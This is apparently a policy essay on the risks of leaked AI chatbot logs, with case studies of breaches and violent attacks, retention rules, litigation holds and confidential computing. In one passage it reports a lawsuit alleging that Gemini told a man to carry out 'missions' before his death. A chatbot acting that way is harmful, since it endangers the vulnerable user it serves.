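The link between a leak and an attack is *proved* if a court finding, an admission or the attacker's use of data available nowhere else shows that the attacker relied on the leaked record. It is *alleged* if police, victims or journalists say so but have not published such evidence. It is only *plausible* if the leak contained what an attacker would need but there is no evidence that anyone used it.

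### Partners and relatives

A jealous husband may be able to read his wife's chatbot conversations just by picking up her phone. He may know her passcode, or share a computer on which her account is still logged in, so the provider's own security doesn't stop him. He also already knows whose conversations he is reading, while a distant hacker would have to break into the company, find a damaging conversation among millions and work out who wrote it.

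A leaked conversation could put someone in danger if their partner reads it. A person planning to leave may have asked a chatbot about lawyers, custody, or how much money to save first. If the partner reads this before the person leaves, the partner has time to stop them. Relatives can also be a danger, for example if they would punish a daughter for a relationship or for leaving the family's religion.

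Some evidence on attackers who know their victims comes from research on cryptocurrency theft. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) studied physical attacks meant to force people to hand over cryptocurrency. The researchers interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks, and analysed another 105 that news outlets had reported between 2014 and 2023. Relatives, friends, partners or business associates took part in five of the 11 attacks described in interviews, but in only 11 of the 105 reported in the news.

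Victims may be less willing to report someone they know, so public lists of attacks may understate the danger from partners and relatives. Ten interviews are also too few to rule out chance. In one of the 11 incidents, an intimate partner used coercion or harm to take the victim's cryptocurrency. Other interviewees said former friends and partners had blackmailed them with old or intimate pictures.

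These offenders usually knew about the victim's money because they knew the victim, and the study did not cover whether anyone had read a chatbot history. So the main reasons to think a dangerous reader is most likely to be someone at home are opportunity and motive. That view is reasonable, but there appears to be no good figure for how often partners read each other's AI conversations.

A large leak would matter most after a separation, when an abuser can no longer access the victim's phone. He could recognise her from a leaked conversation even if it never named her, and the conversation might mention the town she had moved to. This danger is plausible but would be hard to document, because a court can convict a man of assaulting his former wife without establishing how he found her.

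Deleting a conversation protects the user only if the partner has not already read it. A suddenly empty history may also make him suspicious.

### Strangers who harass

Tea, an app on which women share notes about men they might date, asked new users to verify their identity with a selfie or photo identification. In July 2025 it admitted that someone had obtained about 72,000 images from an old storage system. About 13,000 of these were verification pictures, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The images were in unprotected storage on Firebase, the same Google platform that Chat & Ask AI misconfigured.

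Within days, people had reportedly built a website where visitors could view and rate the selfies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tea app fallout worsens as leaked selfies used in rating site* (2025). Many of the photo files recorded where the user had taken the picture, and Willison reported that maps of Tea users were circulating online. Resolver's *Spilling the Tea* describes how users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, compared the photos with social media accounts and in some cases found the women's home addresses. They then wrote posts to shame, mock and sexualise the women. Some of the men Tea users had posted about also became targets.

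The link between this leak and the online harassment is proved, because the harassers shared the leaked pictures. Most claims about what happened to particular women are still allegations. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that four of the lawsuits against Tea each sought $5 million for harassment and *doxxing*, which means publishing someone's private details so that others can target them. One suit also named 4chan and X as defendants. None of these accounts describes a physical attack. Tea shut down part of the app after a second breach that month, according to Fortune's *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women, shuts down* (2025).

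Some AI companies also check their users' age or identity, often through a supplier. A thief who obtained a user's identity document along with their conversations would already know who wrote them.

#### Swatting threats against cancer patients

In November 2023 hackers broke into the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle. They had access for about a week and took patient information that could include names, home addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, according to a Fred Hutch notice (2023). The hackers emailed patients to demand $50 each. They also threatened to have armed police sent to patients' homes.

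The centre confirmed that it knew of the swatting threats and said it had immediately told the FBI and Seattle police, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The theft therefore led to threats. The hackers told a news website that they had not carried out the threats, and there appears to be no report of police going to a patient's home because of them.

Accounts differ on who received the threats, though they could both be true. The hackers said the centre became upset when they threatened to swat patients, which suggests that they were putting pressure on the centre. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), citing The Seattle Times, reports that some patients received such threats themselves.

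A criminal needs only a name and an address to make a swatting threat. An AI provider could delete every conversation and still hold enough account and payment data for someone to threaten its users this way. The conversations could make the threat worse, for instance if a user had told the chatbot that they kept a gun or were afraid of the police.

### Robbers

Cryptocurrency owners are unusually attractive to violent robbers because an owner can send everything in a wallet at once, and nobody can easily reverse the payment. A bank may block or question a large transfer. A robber could use a leaked customer list to find out where cryptocurrency owners live. Ordekian and colleagues found that one user of a Bitcoin forum had dismissed the fear of armed burglary as absurd, asking how a robber would know which house to break into.

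#### Ledger and Coinbase

Ledger, a French company, sells devices for storing the keys to cryptocurrency. In December 2020 someone published the names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 of its customers, but not their keys. The file identified people who probably owned enough cryptocurrency to want a special device for it.

For *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, Abramova and Böhme (2023) emailed a random selection of the leaked addresses and received 104 usable survey responses.

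| What respondents reported | People, out of 104 |
|---|---|
| Blackmail or threats to disclose personal data | 33 |
| Moderate to extreme concern for their physical safety | 30 |
| Attempts to take over their online accounts | 19 |
| Improving the security of their home | 18 |
| Cyberbullying or physical threats | 4 |
| Exposure to a physical threat | 2 |
| No harm at all | 5 |

The survey's two reports of exposure to a physical threat are allegations, with no details of what happened. Respondents may also have blamed Ledger for the effects of another leak, because 28 knew they had been in at least one other breach since January 2020. Customers' fear of attack is better documented than actual attacks. One customer used a temporary email address and phone number but had to give a real postal address to receive the device. Chatbot users don't need anything delivered, so many accounts may hold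 no home address unless the user has typed one or given it for billing.

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, lost more revealing data. Criminals bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer records, in a breach that began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, according to The Record. Coinbase notified customers that the data could include their address, account balance and transaction history. A robber could have used these records to choose the richest customers.

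Coinbase said the thieves wanted to pose as the company and trick customers into moving their money. Michael Arrington, the founder of the news site TechCrunch, warned that the breach could get people killed (Maruccia, *Coinbase hack could get people killed, TechCrunch founder warns*). Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any physical attack to the breach, so the link is only plausible.

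#### Tax records in France

The clearest case of a record leading to an attack involves a French tax agent who looked people up in her office's software. She admitted passing information about a prison officer to three men, who later attacked him and his wife at home, according to Protos' *No release for French tax agent who gave crypto investor details*. Someone had reportedly paid the men €800 because of a dispute over mobile phones found in a prison cell. The officer had moved, but the agent was able to find his new address.

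The agent's admission links the record to the attack, although Gizmodo reported that she told the court she hadn't known what the men would do. Prosecutors also accuse her of selling details about cryptocurrency owners and a judge, but those allegations don't show that anyone attacked them. Like the Coinbase support agents, she had access through her job and needed no hacking skills. Staff at AI companies and their suppliers may have similar access to users' accounts.

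In another French case, intruders targeted a couple in the Somme, in northern France, three times in less than a month. The couple had bought their house from a cryptocurrency millionaire, and the intruders were looking for about €1 million in cryptocurrency that the couple did not own. Local reports blamed a leak of the previous owners' tax details and address, according to The Block's *Attackers keep hitting the wrong house in rural France* (2026). A court in Amiens sentenced two men for their part in the third attempt, but the link to the leak is only alleged.

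Attackers have also hurt their targets' relatives. According to Fortune (2026), three men in France tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours in January 2026 to get $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son. They gave up when they discovered that the son did not trade cryptocurrency. Fortune does not link this attack to a leak. Other French attackers have targeted the family of a cryptocurrency company's head and the father of an entrepreneur, according to an overview by the security researcher Olejnik.

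The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis blames a compromise of French tax-agency records for making France the centre of violent attacks on cryptocurrency owners (The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026)). The compromise may explain part of the rise in attacks, but robbers have other ways to find targets. When French prosecutors announced charges against 88 people, ten of them minors, over 12 cases of kidnapping and extortion, the authorities urged cryptocurrency owners not to reveal too much on social media (The Block's *French prosecutors charge 88 individuals linked to crypto wrench attacks* (2026)).

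Ordekian and colleagues found 105 attacks in news reports. In 27, the victims were professionals or public figures in the cryptocurrency business, whom a robber could have found without a leak. In 11, the victim already knew an attacker. For the remaining attacks, at least 67, the reports did not reliably explain how the attackers had chosen the victim.

Someone who asks a chatbot how to divide their savings in a divorce may reveal as much about their wealth as Coinbase's records did about its customers. But most people keep their savings in a bank or a pension, which a robber cannot easily take by force. The danger is greatest for the few users whose logs show both a home address and large cryptocurrency holdings.

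### Authorities

Some disclosures are dangerous because the police may read them. Dozens of countries punish sex between men, and some punish abortion or blasphemy. A user who asks how to tell his parents that he is gay may have written evidence against himself if he lives in a country that punishes sex between men. The same message would not interest the police in most of Europe. Large AI providers have users almost everywhere, so a single stolen archive could contain many incriminating messages.

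A government may be able to order a provider to hand over a known suspect's conversations, and AI companies sometimes report users to the police on their own initiative. A leak would also let officials search the published conversations for people they had never suspected. If they used a language model, the search would be much like the one for an affair in Enron's emails. This is plausible, but no well-known prosecution has begun with a leaked chatbot conversation.

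Corrupt officials can also use private information for their own gain. Police officers took part in five of the 105 attacks on cryptocurrency owners that Ordekian and colleagues collected from news reports. The officers forced owners to go to police stations and extorted them with false reports and accusations. An officer with a leaked chat log could use a real confession instead.

### Self-harm after exposure

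A leak could be especially dangerous for people who were already suicidal, as some Chat & Ask AI users seem to have been. But suicide rarely has a single cause, and someone who dies after a leak may also have been ill, in debt or going through a divorce.

The reports of suicides after the Vastaamo and Ashley Madison breaches remain allegations. The Finnish court's view that the Vastaamo emails threatened patients' lives or health concerned how serious the threats were, not whether they had caused a death.

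A count of deaths is not enough to show whether a breach led to suicides. At 13 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly Finland's national rate, a group of 33,000 would have about four a year without any breach, or about 15 between the Vastaamo emails in October 2020 and March 2024. That month, a lawyer for patients said that at least a few had died by suicide. The normal rate among psychotherapy patients is probably higher, so "at least a few" deaths could fit either a large effect or none.

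A coroner examining a particular death could learn more, for example from a note that mentioned the leak or from relatives who saw the person's reaction, but might still conclude only that the leak contributed. Exposure can be dangerous for someone in crisis, even though the number of deaths is uncertain.

### How often leaks lead to attacks

Severe violence is documented but appears rare relative to the number of people whose records leak. Fortune reports 72 documented attacks on cryptocurrency owners in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. The Ledger and Coinbase breaches together involved about 341,000 customer records. Even if all 72 attacks had been on people in those two breaches, only about one in 4,700 of those people would have been attacked that year. The true number of attacks is higher, because some victims stay silent for fear that publicity will attract other attackers.

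No public dataset gives a rate of attacks per leaked record, and the Ledger survey can't be used to calculate one. Two of its 104 respondents (1.9%) reported exposure to a physical threat, but Abramova and Böhme had sent about 31,600 invitations, and people who had suffered harm may have been more likely to answer. If nobody else they emailed had faced a physical threat, the rate would be about one in 16,000, roughly 300 times lower. That figure isn't a reliable estimate either, because many recipients probably never saw the invitation.

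The survey was also too small to measure very rare harms. If one customer in 10,000 were attacked, a random sample of 104 would have about a 1% chance of including a victim.

Better figures would require police to record how attackers found their victims. This is difficult because an ordinary person's address is in the files of shops, banks and government offices, and several of these may have leaked. Researchers at Dragos could trace thefts because they had put each secret in only one prompt. Similarly, if an attacker repeated something the victim had told only a chatbot, that would be much better evidence of where he got his information. Police would still have to rule out someone who had read the conversation on the victim's phone.

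## Limits on how long conversations are kept

A thief can't steal a conversation that the provider has already deleted, and a court can't order the provider to hand it over. Limits on the *retention period*, which is how long a provider keeps a record before deleting it, can therefore prevent harm by removing the record before anyone obtains it. How much they help depends on when the period starts and which copies the limits don't cover.

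### What providers promise

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* set out the retention rules for ordinary consumer accounts. Replika, a popular companion app, sets out its rules in its privacy policy. Meta's general privacy policy gives no fixed period, and according to a passage quoted by ConductAtlas, the company decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis".

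| Provider | Saved chats | Deleted chats | Temporary chats | Flagged chats | Chats used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | Up to 30 days | May stay longer for security reasons | De-identified copies may outlast deletion |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Gone within 30 days | At least 30 days | Text up to 2 years, risk scores up to 7 | De-identified copies up to 5 years |
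| Google | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Gone, except those that human reviewers have read | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a human reviews them | Up to 3 years if a human reviews them |
| Meta | Case by case | Users can delete all their chats | Not saved | Case by case | Case by case |
| Replika | Text 24 months, photos and voice messages 12 | Users must close the account to clear the whole history | None listed | May stay while the account is open | Small anonymised portions |

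The figure for Anthropic's temporary chats comes from *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026). Meta does set fixed retention periods for some products. For example, it says it keeps transcripts of voice conversations on its Quest headsets for up to a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic start their 30-day deletion period only when the user deletes a chat, so someone who never deletes anything may have a log going back to their first day of use. Google and Replika remove old chats even if the user does nothing.

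Deleting a chat can also leave copies behind. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, then keeps them for up to three years, and the user can't delete them. If someone uploads a medical scan to ChatGPT and it is saved to their file library, deleting the conversation does not delete the scan. Replika users can edit what the app remembers about them, but they can't clear their whole message history and keep the account, according to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations?*

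Anthropic introduced its five-year limit in 2025 for users who let it train models on their chats (*Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025). The limit for flagged text is two years, but this text may be more damaging if leaked, since the software flags chats that seem to break Anthropic's rules.

### How much a limit removes

Someone who has 10 conversations a week and deletes none has 1,560 stored after three years (10 × 52 × 3). A two-year limit would reduce that to 1,040, and a 30-day limit to about 43 (10 × 30 ÷ 7).

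An intruder who stays in the system also sees new conversations as they arrive. If a user has *r* conversations a week, the provider keeps each one for *T* weeks, and the intruder has access for *D* weeks, then

conversations exposed ≈ r(T + D)

*T* covers what is on file when the intruder arrives, and *D* covers what the user writes afterwards.

| Limit | Exposed if the intruder copies everything and leaves | Exposed if the intruder stays for 26 weeks |
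|---|---|---|
| None, after three years | 1,560 | 1,820 |
| Two years | 1,040 | 1,300 |
| 18 months | 780 | 1,040 |
| 30 days | 43 | 303 |
| 72 hours | 4 | 264 |
| Nothing stored | 0 | 260 |

A 30-day retention limit reduces what an intruder gets by 97% in a quick theft and by 83% if the intruder stays for half a year. In the longer case, reducing the limit further to 72 hours hardly helps. Both kinds of theft happen. Vastaamo's thief needed less than four minutes, while the attackers Dragos detected had been stealing prompts from one provider or another since mid-July without anyone noticing. For a long intrusion, detecting the thief sooner protects users more than cutting an already short retention period.

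The formula assumes that people chat at a steady rate. Many people use a chatbot more as time goes on, so recent conversations make up a larger share of the log, and a short limit removes somewhat less than the table shows.

Many users may have had only one conversation that could seriously hurt them if it leaked. If it took place at a random time in the past three years, the chance that it is still stored when a thief makes a quick copy is less than 3% with a 30-day limit and about 67% with a two-year limit. A short limit also leaves the thief less text to identify the user from.

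All of this depends on the provider keeping its promise, which Fireworks AI failed to do with Notion users' chats.

### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

A *legal hold* is a duty to preserve records for a lawsuit, and it overrides normal deletion. In 2025, the court in a copyright case imposed one on the deleted chats of most ChatGPT users, who had no part in the dispute.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any of them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had deleted.

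Wang (2025) was not satisfied with OpenAI's response in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. On 13 May, she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add little. Wang pointed to a hypothetical she had raised in January, about a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, then deletes the chats after hearing about the lawsuit. If such people deleted more than others, the remaining logs would understate the copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, calling this a "permissible inference".

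That is a good reason to check the deleted chats but a weaker reason to keep them all. A random sample could have tested whether the deleted chats differed from the rest while keeping far less private text. Wang invited the two sides to propose such a test, and the court later ordered a sampling exercise. The results are blacked out in the public version of a later filing.

#### Whose chats OpenAI had to keep

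The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most customers of OpenAI's developer service. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers with a zero-data-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Someone asking about a divorce from a personal account therefore lost the normal deletion rules that still applied to employees using ChatGPT Enterprise.

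Temporary chats were included too. Some users were angry to discover that OpenAI still had conversations they had deleted, and one complaint on X drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the two sides had negotiated the change, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

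In October 2025, OpenAI said that it was storing user data from April to September of that year, that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and that it was not giving the data to the Times. The company does not appear to have since announced that it has deleted the data. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist 18 months later.

#### The 20 million logs

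The news organisations also wanted to examine logs that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It therefore did not include the deleted chats that OpenAI was holding under the May 2025 order.

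OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that a search had linked to the news organisations' work. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million. She reasoned that even chats with no copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. She thought users would be protected by the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the other side could use the data (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)).

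ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld her decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument. He noted that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring the court to choose the option that least burdened users' privacy, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

Using a sample protects only the people left out of it. The restrictions on lawyers and their experts would not stop a thief. Removing identifying details also proved difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered logs with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation, and Wang said the data was unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions the next month. Some of the restored text may have been harmless, but any personal details in it could help a reader identify the user.

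Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered it to hand over two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, again without identifying details, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). Together, her orders cover 108 million conversations, or fewer if the collections overlap.

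In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. They also allege that the 78 million logs came from a de-identified collection that OpenAI already had and could search, although it had told the court it could not search its logs for their articles.

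These are one side's claims, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request. If OpenAI did have such a collection, deleting a chat from an account would not have removed it from the collection, because the company's deletion promise excludes chats it has already de-identified.

In November 2026, both sides were still waiting for a ruling that could settle much of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). There appear to be no reports of outsiders obtaining the preserved chats or the logs produced for the lawyers.

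### Laws that limit retention

A New Jersey bill, A5607, would generally stop chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years. It would also ban the sale of logs and restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling. Companies could face a $5,000 penalty per violation, and users could sue for their losses and legal costs (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

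New Jersey's bill A5607 follows a model bill written by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. An Assembly committee approved A5607 on 19 October 2026, and in mid-November it was before a second committee. It still had to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature.

For someone who has 10 conversations a week, the two-year limit would remove a third of a three-year log. Google's default and Replika's rule for text already meet the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to delete chats older than two years that users had left in their accounts, including some that users wanted to keep, unless an exception let the companies keep them. The bill could have a bigger effect on the copies that Anthropic keeps for five years for training and Google keeps for three years for review, if the final law treats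 de-identified text as a chat log.

Few other American proposals seem to focus on deletion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and records whether each restricts training, advertising, or the collection and sharing of data. Michigan's SB 760, for example, had passed one chamber with rules on training and on collection or sharing. The tracker has no category for retention limits, but a bill could still contain one, so this is only weak evidence that such limits are rare. Giella describes California's and New York's existing laws on companion chatbots as safety measures.

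Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only as long as necessary for their purposes (Article 5(1)(e)) and gives people a right to have data erased (Article 17), as ConductAtlas notes. The time limit isn't a fixed number of days or years, but it can be stricter than New Jersey's cap, because a company that needs a chat for only 30 days should not keep it for two years. It is harder to enforce, however, because the company describes its own purposes and an outsider can't easily judge whether it kept a particular chat too long.

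A foreign court can also stop a provider from deleting conversations. For more than four months in 2025, the American order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats from Europe that European law might have required it to erase.

### What providers need the text for

#### Saved history

Some users want to reread advice or continue an old conversation, which requires the full text. Because only the user knows which chats are worth keeping, a provider could delete chats after a set time unless the user chose to save them. It could warn users first so that they don't lose anything by accident. Google's adjustable limit is fairly similar, but users choose one period for all their chats.

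Replacing old chats with a short summary would protect privacy less than it seems to. ChatGPT's memories, for example, are much shorter than the conversations behind them, but a thief would probably find a list of someone's diagnoses and family problems easier to use than the full log.

#### Detecting abuse

Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours to protect users and the public and in case its systems fail. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*. The tenfold difference suggests that 30 days is not technically necessary, though the companies may be looking for different kinds of abuse.

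Software can check a message as it arrives, so routine screening needs little storage. Investigators may need older text if a pattern appears only over several weeks, or if someone reports a scammer afterward. This justifies keeping suspicious conversations longer than ordinary ones.

Anthropic keeps text and scores for different periods, which shows that long-term monitoring does not always need the user's words. A score can reveal that someone has repeatedly broken the rules, though it would also be embarrassing if leaked. Keeping flagged text for two years is harder to justify when the text turns out to be innocent. If a novelist's murder scene triggers the software, for example, the provider could delete the chat once a reviewer has cleared it.

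#### Evidence for injured people

Lawsuits over chatbot harm are the best argument for keeping full conversations. *Meta ai incognito chats* reports that ChatGPT logs are central to lawsuits over mass shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University. The family of a 36-year-old man is also suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot told him to carry out a series of "missions" leading up to his death.

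A risk score or a summary would help little in such a case, because the dispute is about what the chatbot wrote and what information it already had about the user. The victims of a shooting also could not have saved a copy of the conversation themselves, because they had no access to the attacker's account.

Meta's Incognito Chat takes the opposite approach. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg described it as the first major AI product that keeps no log of conversations on servers. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) adds that conversations disappear by default when the session ends. If this works as described, someone who later broke into the servers would find no conversations to steal, but a grieving family would also be unable to recover a relative's chats. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta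 AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company can't see what users asked. Meta would also lose any evidence that its chatbot had responded well.

If a family asks for a relative's chats six months after his death, a provider with a two-year limit would still have the conversations from the last 18 months of his life, while one with a 30-day limit would have none. Families in many US states have about two years to sue over a death, so a provider with a 30-day limit could delete the evidence long before their deadline.

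Keeping everyone's chats for years would expose hundreds of millions of people for the sake of a small number of lawsuits. It would be better for the provider to preserve the chats from a single account when relatives, victims' lawyers or the police give notice of a possible claim. The court made OpenAI preserve chats from nearly everyone because the news organisations could not say which conversations they needed, but a family knows whose account matters. The provider could store the preserved chats separately until a court decided whether anyone should see them.

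A freeze works only if the chats still exist when the notice arrives. It can't recover a conversation the user deleted months earlier, and a provider can't always tell in advance which conversations will matter. Anthropic's two-year rule might preserve a chat that its software had flagged, but a chatbot could encourage someone's delusions without triggering a flag. With Google's default of 18 months, a family that gave notice within six months would still get the last year of conversations. The drawback is that every other user with 10 conversations a week would have 780 on file that a thief could copy.

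## Encryption and processing the provider cannot read

A provider could keep those 780 conversations and still make them nearly useless to a thief by storing them so that only the user can decrypt them. Chatbot companies commonly encrypt chats already, but they hold the keys, so anyone who takes over their systems can get the keys too.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, their phone encrypts it first, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can't read it. The provider's server decrypts it on arrival, because the model normally needs the unencrypted text to answer. The provider then usually encrypts the saved copy on its disks, with a key that its own systems can fetch whenever the user reopens the chat.

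Disk encryption protects the user from a thief who steals a disk from the data centre, but not from an employee with access to the key or an intruder who takes over a system that has it. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes chat messages as sitting in the cloud as plain text, open to inspection or storage. That is accurate while the model is processing a message, but too strong for a copy on an encrypted disk. Some of the attackers Dragos detected were copying prompts at about the processing stage.

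*End-to-end encryption* prevents the company carrying a message between two people from reading it, because only the sender's and recipient's phones hold the keys. With a chatbot, the recipient is a program on the provider's server, so the provider normally holds the recipient's key. To keep the provider from reading the conversation, a designer has to isolate the program from the company that runs it or avoid sending the server any readable text.

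### Four designs

| Design | Who holds the keys | Where plain text exists | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage encrypted with the user's key | The user | The user's device, and the provider's server while the model answers | The provider can still read new messages |
| Trusted execution environment | The user's device and the isolated hardware | The user's device and the isolated hardware | Users have to trust the chip makers and the software |
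| Model on the user's device | The user | The user's device | Only smaller models fit |
| Computation on encrypted data | The user | The user's device | Far too slow for a large chatbot |

An app can encrypt each conversation with the user's key, which the provider never has, before uploading it for storage. This would have protected the saved chats that Chat & Ask AI left open, because anyone who copied the files would have got scrambled text. It does not protect against an intruder who can read messages as they reach the provider. That intruder would see every new conversation and any old one the user continued during the intrusion, because the app has to resend the earlier text for the model to follow the conversation. Users who lose their key may also be unable to recover their saved conversations.

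A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It encrypts its memory, so even an administrator of the server should see only scrambled data. Before sending anything, the user's device checks what software is running in the TEE.

If the model runs on the user's phone, the question never has to leave it. But memory limits the size of the model a phone can run. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a recent phone, while one with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes. Apple runs some models on the device but sends the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning, to servers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

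A server can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a user wants a server to add 3 and 5 without learning either number. Her phone adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and sends 103 and 205. The server returns 308, and the phone subtracts 300 to get 8. *Homomorphic encryption* extends this idea to multiplication as well as addition, which is enough in principle to run a language model. But a model performs billions of these operations for every word, and each takes much more computation when the data is encrypted. Biderman and colleagues write that privacy techniques other than trusted execution environments (TEEs) either reduce the quality of the answers or are several orders of magnitude slower. At 1,000 times slower, a five-second answer would take 83 minutes. Apple uses homomorphic encryption for small lookups, such as matching a landmark in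 a photograph.

### One message from phone to answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot that runs in a TEE how to leave her husband. The details vary between products, but a careful design works roughly like this:

1. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one character of the software would produce a completely different fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprint and a new public key, using a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for.
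2. The woman's phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public list of approved software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing. This exchange is *remote attestation*.
3. The phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts her question with it.
4. A relay belonging to another company passes the encrypted question on without her IP address. The provider's ordinary servers direct it to the right machine but cannot read it.
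5. The TEE decrypts the question and passes it through a protected connection to the chip that runs the model. Outside her phone, this is the only place where the question and the answer exist as plain text.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer, sends it back and erases the text. Her phone decrypts the answer.

Biderman and colleagues built a similar system on Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a confidential mode. Their software also signs each message and gives it a single-use number, so an attacker can't alter a message or resend an old one. Not every AI chip has such a mode. A paper on confidential inference from Anthropic describes a second approach, in which a protected area of an ordinary processor acts as a bridge to the AI chip. The same hardware can protect a company's model from theft, so AI companies have a commercial reason to develop it even without demand from users.

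Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that the chip's confidential mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7% and hardly slowed large models with long inputs.

In attestation, a matching fingerprint shows that the server is running the published software. That software could still save a copy of every question, so someone has to check its code, and users have to hope that someone competent has done so.

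### Systems in use

| System | What people use it for | Where the provider's side handles plain text | Saved history on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | Isolated servers, including TEEs on Google Cloud | None |
| Google Private AI Compute | Some AI features on Pixel phones | Isolated hardware in Google's data centres | None |
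| WhatsApp Private Processing | Message summaries and writing help | TEEs | None |
| Proton Lumo | A general chatbot | Proton's own servers, without a TEE | Encrypted with the user's key |
| Confer | A general chatbot | TEEs | Encrypted with the user's key |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud, with Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the building and the machines there, but Apple controls the software, and iPhones use only servers whose software Apple has approved.

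Outsiders can check more about Private Cloud Compute than about most of its rivals. Apple publishes the compiled software for inspection and promises researchers access to working servers in a research mode. It also keeps a record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, and it can add entries but can't quietly remove them. For components that could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so forging one manufacturer's signature is not enough to pass.

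The Google Cloud version lacked some of these protections when it started. Apple said it would phase them in during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year, while Apple's own servers kept running in parallel. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers Apple's controls over the system that prepares its servers. It gives some assurance about Apple's procedures, but the period it covers ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the expansion.

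Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features such as voice recorder summaries on Pixel phones and Magic Cue, which suggests information from the user's apps. Before the launch, the security company NCC Group found three flaws in the attestation software and a timing flaw in the relay that could in some conditions have revealed who had sent a request. Google rated the timing flaw low-risk because many people use the relay at once, and said it was working on fixes. The ordinary Gemini app does not work this way, and Google normally keeps conversations there, such as one about a divorce, for 18 months.

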